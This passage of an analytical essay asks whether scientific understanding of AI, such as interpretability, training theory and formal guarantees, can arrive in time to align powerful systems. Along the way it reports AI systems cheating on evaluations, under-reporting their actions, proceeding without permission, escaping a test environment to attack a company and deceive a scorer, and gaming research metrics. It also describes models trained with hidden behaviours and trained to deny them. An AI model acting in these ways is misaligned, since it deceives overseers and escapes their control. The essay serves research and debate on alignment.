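| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, although the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Cheating rates varied widely between models, and some of the most capable models cheated least, which suggests that making models capable does not inevitably make them cheat. The results do not show whether those models have better aims or are better at recognising tests.

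Alignment does not automatically improve from one version to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in that it was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the company wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

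OpenAI followed the process that supporters of iteration recommend. It found a failure, gave up a release, and within two months had a model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The episode also shows that one round of training can improve a model's capabilities and make its alignment worse.

### The argument from a single critical try

All these mistakes left someone able to correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long worked on AI risk, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the most important mistake will not. Their argument has four main steps:

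1. Developers grow AI systems by training and do not design their goals. Training selects for good behaviour in training, which many different goals could produce.
2. A much more capable system will have options that it never had before, and goals that led to the same behaviour may then lead to different behaviour. Natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people later invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
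3. Developers can test a system only while it is too weak to defeat them, but the methods have to work when it is strong enough.
4. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to try again.

They compare the task with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. In an earlier essay published by MIRI, the research institute where both men work, Yudkowsky says he would not call any of the difficulties impossible if people had a hundred years. He points out that most networks used much worse functions for decades before the rectified unit, even though it is extremely simple. He expects people to reach the critical try with alignment methods as poor as those older functions.

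In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems can deceive, cheat and resist correction in ways that researchers can study. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether lessons from the last safe system will apply to the first dangerous one.

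The forum post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates the pessimistic answer with Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam-powered vehicle of 1769. It had no brakes, and by one account he crashed it into a wall. Steam pumps had never needed brakes, so engineers could not have learned from pumps that a vehicle would. A commenter replies that developers will train many systems of gradually increasing size, and that a problem could appear at any step but is not likely to appear at every step.

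Deep learning gives some support to both views. The step sizes found with µP carry over from small networks to much larger ones, and a theory explains roughly why. But HybridNorm looked good at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. Nobody has a comparable theory of which alignment results carry over, so the commenter's confidence seems too high. But Yudkowsky and Soares also need evidence to go from "this might fail" to "this will probably fail", and they rely mostly on analogies.

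Evidence about ordinary mistakes does not settle the question. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model that sorted them rated 79 per cent as causing no damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 per cent as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can report only what they notice. More fundamentally, today's agents could not have caused the kind of failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Holden Karnofsky makes this point in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* using King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still had power over them.

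### Olah's scale of difficulty

Anthropic says it does not know how hard alignment will be, and warns that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. In 2023 Chris Olah, one of its founders, drew a scale of possible difficulty with five labels. The last column below lists the knowledge required, inferred from how people solved, or tried to solve, each problem he chose.

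| Level | What it would mean for alignment | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Existing training methods are nearly enough | Recipes that work |
| Steam engine | Developers can fix failures as they find them | Reliable records of what fails and what helps |
| Apollo programme | Success takes a huge effort with few full trials | Theory good enough to calculate much of the result beforehand |
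| P versus NP | Years of effort by able people may not be enough | A fundamental idea that nobody yet has |
| Impossible | No method will work | Evidence strong enough to persuade people to stop |

The P versus NP question in computer science asks whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Testing many programs cannot answer it, because it concerns all possible programs. The Apollo engineers had few chances to land on the Moon, but they could calculate a spacecraft's path from Newton's laws and test most of its parts on the ground.

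Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away failures that are easy to detect, a problem he puts at the steam-engine level or easier. But some important failures may be hard to detect, because a model may misbehave only when it meets a hidden trigger, or may recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic thinks that repeatedly refining its training methods might be enough if alignment is fairly easy, but that a harder case would depend on interpretability, the study of what computations inside a network produce its behaviour.

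Some readers think Olah's labels measure total effort rather than describe the kind of work. The difference matters for the steam engine. *How hard a problem is alignment* notes that people used steam engines effectively for quite a while, even though the engines often exploded and killed people.

### What people learned from exploding boilers

In 1803 one of Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed several men. He responded by adding a second safety valve and a lead plug designed to melt if the boiler ran dry. This was ordinary trial and error, and it was not enough to stop boilers from exploding. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) reports that explosions on American steamboats killed about 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848.

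Engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought that red-hot metal split water into hydrogen, which then exploded, and many believed that a gradual rise in pressure would tear a boiler open harmlessly. From 1830 a committee of the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested these ideas, and the US Treasury paid for its apparatus. The committee found no hydrogen, and by deliberately bursting boilers it showed that a gradual rise in pressure could cause a violent explosion. Like Santurkar's experiments on batch normalization, these tests ruled out mistaken explanations without supplying a complete theory.

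Making steamboats safer took regulation as well as knowledge. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, but explosions continued. A law in 1852 limited boiler pressure, required engineers to be licensed and required every boiler to be tested yearly. Deaths fell, although the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than a thousand people.

AI developers may be at a similar stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, and quotes the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra calling for a new science and for rules that apply to everyone.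 The boiler history supports her on both points, since owners competing for passengers did not take enough precautions until the law required all of them to.

AI developers have less time to learn from accidents than boiler makers did. The United States took 22 years to get from the first Franklin Institute experiments to an effective law, but boilers changed fairly slowly during that period. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra in two months. The worst AI accident might also be too large to recover from, whereas plenty of people were left to investigate and rebuild even after the *Sultana* disaster.

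The most important difference is that inspectors could safely test a boiler under harsher conditions than it would face in use. In the yearly test, they filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working limit. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler would leak or crack without a violent explosion. A boiler also could not behave differently because it was being tested. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI system that might be able to escape human control. Giving it a real opportunity to escape would be dangerous, and a simulated one is informative only if the system does not recognise the simulation.

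## Can scientific understanding of AI systems arrive in time to help align them?

Without a safe equivalent of the boiler test, developers of a powerful AI system may have to predict its behaviour from an understanding of how it works. Several kinds of understanding might help, and each would support a different claim about safety.

| Kind of understanding | What it could certify | What it would leave open |
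|---|---|---|
| Regularities in behaviour | How often a model fails in conditions like those of the tests | Behaviour in new conditions, or when the model recognises a test |
| Mechanisms inside a trained model | That a particular computation, such as one for deceiving users, is present | Whether the search missed others |
| A theory of training | What sort of model a training method tends to produce | What one particular model has learned |
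| A mathematical guarantee | That a system meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers | Whether the requirement and the assumptions are right |

Developers already have many records of how models behave in tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that may change if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

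With a theory of training, developers might know what to expect from a model before they build it. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will identify the variables regulators need to describe large models clearly. But they want the theory to describe overall quantities, such as average error, which a hidden trigger like the one in the insecure-code experiment may hardly change. The theory alone therefore probably could not show that a particular model is safe.

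### How researchers find features and circuits

Interpretability researchers began by studying single units. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that some units in image networks detect cars, partly by detecting wheels underneath. But in language models, most units respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across many units.

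Suppose a layer passes on only two numbers, but has to represent three concepts. It can give them these patterns:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect A, a program multiplies the layer's two numbers by the matching numbers in A's pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. This gives 1 when only A is present, and 0 when only B or only C is. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for A, B and C give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is weaker but still identifies the right concepts. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and the information is lost. The trick works only if few concepts are present at once.

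In a real model, nobody knows the patterns beforehand. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that turns a layer's output, *x*, into a much longer list, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. A common version trains it to minimise:

(distance between *x* and the rebuilt *x*)² + *k* × (sum of the entries of *f*)

The entries of *f* cannot be negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero. Each entry that remains active should stand for one concept, which researchers call a feature. They guess its meaning from the passages that activate it most strongly, or ask an AI system to do so. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

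Researchers can also test a feature's effect by changing its strength. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A circuit is a group of features that act on one another. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas activates and combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Amodei says that there may be millions of circuits and that researchers, working by hand, have traced only a small number.

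### Full explanations and useful tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists serious weaknesses in these methods. When researchers replaced activity inside GPT-4 with a version rebuilt from 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The increase is smaller than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, but nobody can be sure that the activity missing from the rebuilt version is harmless.

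The features also depend on the text researchers use to find them. One autoencoder trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while one trained on chats did. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a feature. A feature describes what the network represents at some point in its calculation, and finding out how the weights produce it takes further work.

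Some researchers want to explain a network well enough to predict what it will do with any input. They have come closest with very small networks. One transformer learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, and researchers worked out only afterwards that its method was based on waves. Other researchers mainly want tools that help with a practical task. Sharkey and colleagues count both as understanding, and accept that even confused concepts can be useful.

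An auditor may need only one good clue to find a fault in a model, so an incomplete tool can be valuable. Showing that a model has no dangerous goal is much harder, because the goal could be in the part the tool misses. Using incomplete tools to find faults is therefore more likely to produce results soon, but it cannot give the assurance people would want before trusting a very powerful system.

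### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test how useful interpretability tools are by hiding a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Others apparently succeeded without them, so it is hard to tell how much the tools helped.

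Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of an open language model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model, with or without one extra tool, and made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

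With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool used another AI system to write many varied passages for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and a technique that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

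Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity did better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, averaged over five such tools. There was almost no gain on models that had learned from example conversations. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training might resemble either group, or neither.

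The agent may have been part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up relevant evidence that the agent ignored or misread. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better one might get more out of the same tools. Still, the results suggest that a tool shouldn't be judged by whether its output looks informative.

### What a mathematical guarantee would require

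A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. The one-parameter network multiplies its input by *w*, so if *w* is 5 and the input is between 0 and 2, the output cannot exceed 10. This holds for every input in that range, and there are infinitely many, so no one could test them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind about what an AI system does to the world. Their proposal has three parts:

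- a world model, which describes mathematically what would follow from the system's actions
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check

If the verifier can check each plan before the system acts on it, no one has to know how the network produced the plan. Engineers already use formal models and specifications for aircraft controllers and robots. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and later theory helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

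The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose that a proof covers *n* steps and that the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. The real system then stays safe with a probability of at least:

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

For 1,000 steps, an *ε* of one in a thousand guarantees only 37 per cent, while one in a million guarantees 99.9 per cent.

The main objection is that no one can yet describe the world or define harm precisely enough. For example, developers might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which is an unsolved problem in interpretability. A world model would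 often have to include people too, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand.

They reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier can require the plan to be safe in all of these cases. More ambitiously, they argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm people, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This is a reasonable argument that such a model is possible, but not that people could build it in time or check that it was right. Their most convincing reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

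The calculation may also take too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that checking even simple properties of networks with rectified units is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Each unit either passes on its signal or blocks it, so 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. These are worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Checking plans instead of the network avoids this difficulty but requires the world model. Guarantees therefore look most promising for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers can describe, and least promising for a general assistant.

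### The race between understanding and capability

Amodei argues that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. In April 2025, he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those estimates, such AI could exist several years before people can reliably diagnose its problems.

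Amodei proposed speeding up interpretability research and slowing down the development of stronger models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he urged other companies and universities to do more. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two over China. They could use part of that lead to understand their models before building stronger ones. The AuditBench results from February 2026 suggest that Anthropic was still far from its goal.

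Better understanding can also speed up capability, which would make it harder for alignment work to keep up. Simon and colleagues want their theory to improve performance for the same compute as well as help with safety, and companies already use µP to train larger models. This is less of a concern for a way to find hidden objectives, which mostly helps auditors, than for a formula for step sizes, which mostly helps people build bigger systems.

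Theory has often come long after the technology, which is another reason to doubt that scientific understanding of AI systems will arrive in time to help align them. In deep learning, partial explanations of SwiGLU and of one of the transformer's advantages took six and seven years, respectively. Companies now replace their models within months, but they have kept the transformer, so a late explanation of it can still be useful. Partial knowledge can also help before a full theory exists, as it did when the Franklin Institute's experiments ruled out wrong ideas about boilers.

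### Can AI systems do the missing research?

The timing would change if AI systems could do the research on understanding and aligning AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models on choosing good experiments, a skill this research requires. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem.

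A model's efficiency here is the amount of computing an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours on one chip and the model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

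None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this is weaker evidence against AI originality than it seems. The best human experts had the advantage of measuring how much results varied by chance and ignoring improvements smaller than that, whereas the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

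AI agents have also made progress on alignment problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was:

(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

The score measures how far a result moves from the teacher's accuracy towards the accuracy the strong model could reach. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent, a result of 75 per cent scores 0.75. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of improving existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that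 automating this kind of research is already practical.

However, the best method scored only 0.47 when Anthropic applied it to programming, and it gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system. The agents had partly exploited peculiarities of the models and data they were given. Some also cheated, including one that found that the most common answer to mathematics problems was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer.

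Chen, Wen and Kirchner later paid more attention to whether the results carried over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they had agents work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. The agents' best methods worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures where the researchers had proposed any. The comparison favoured the agents, because each human idea was tried once, without revision, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of runs and excluded those results.

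### Research without a clear score

Each of these experiments gave the agents a number to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method for four of their problems, and Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the models depend on quick feedback.

Much alignment research has no numerical measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear tests of success, from fuzzy ones, which depend on judgement. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model is a fuzzy task, and people may be systematically wrong about it. An agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers do not notice, even if it is not trying to deceive them.

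Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more assumptions than human-written ones, because copies of the same model may write them all. Researchers in other fields often discover such errors later, but in alignment a disaster could happen before they do.

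AI systems do not yet seem to judge research proposals better than people do. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers could be wrong about which proposal is better, but there is no better standard for assessing the models' choices.

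People can trust a computer-checked proof even if an AI system found it in a way they do not understand, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Informal review is less reliable. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes AI agents that designed algorithms and proofs while other AI reviewers criticised their work. The reviewers caught many mistakes but could not guarantee correctness, and the paper calls verification the central bottleneck.

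If someone could write down exactly what a safe system must do, AI might supply the proof that a system does it. But a proof checker cannot detect that a theorem is about the wrong thing, so people would still have to make sure the world model and the definition of harm were right.

Benchmarks with planted faults are a more modest way to give a vaguely defined task a clear measure of success. Researchers know which faults they planted, so they can check whether an auditing tool finds them, and AI agents could use those results to improve the tools by trial and error at very little cost. How far anyone could trust the tools would depend on whether real faults resemble the planted ones.
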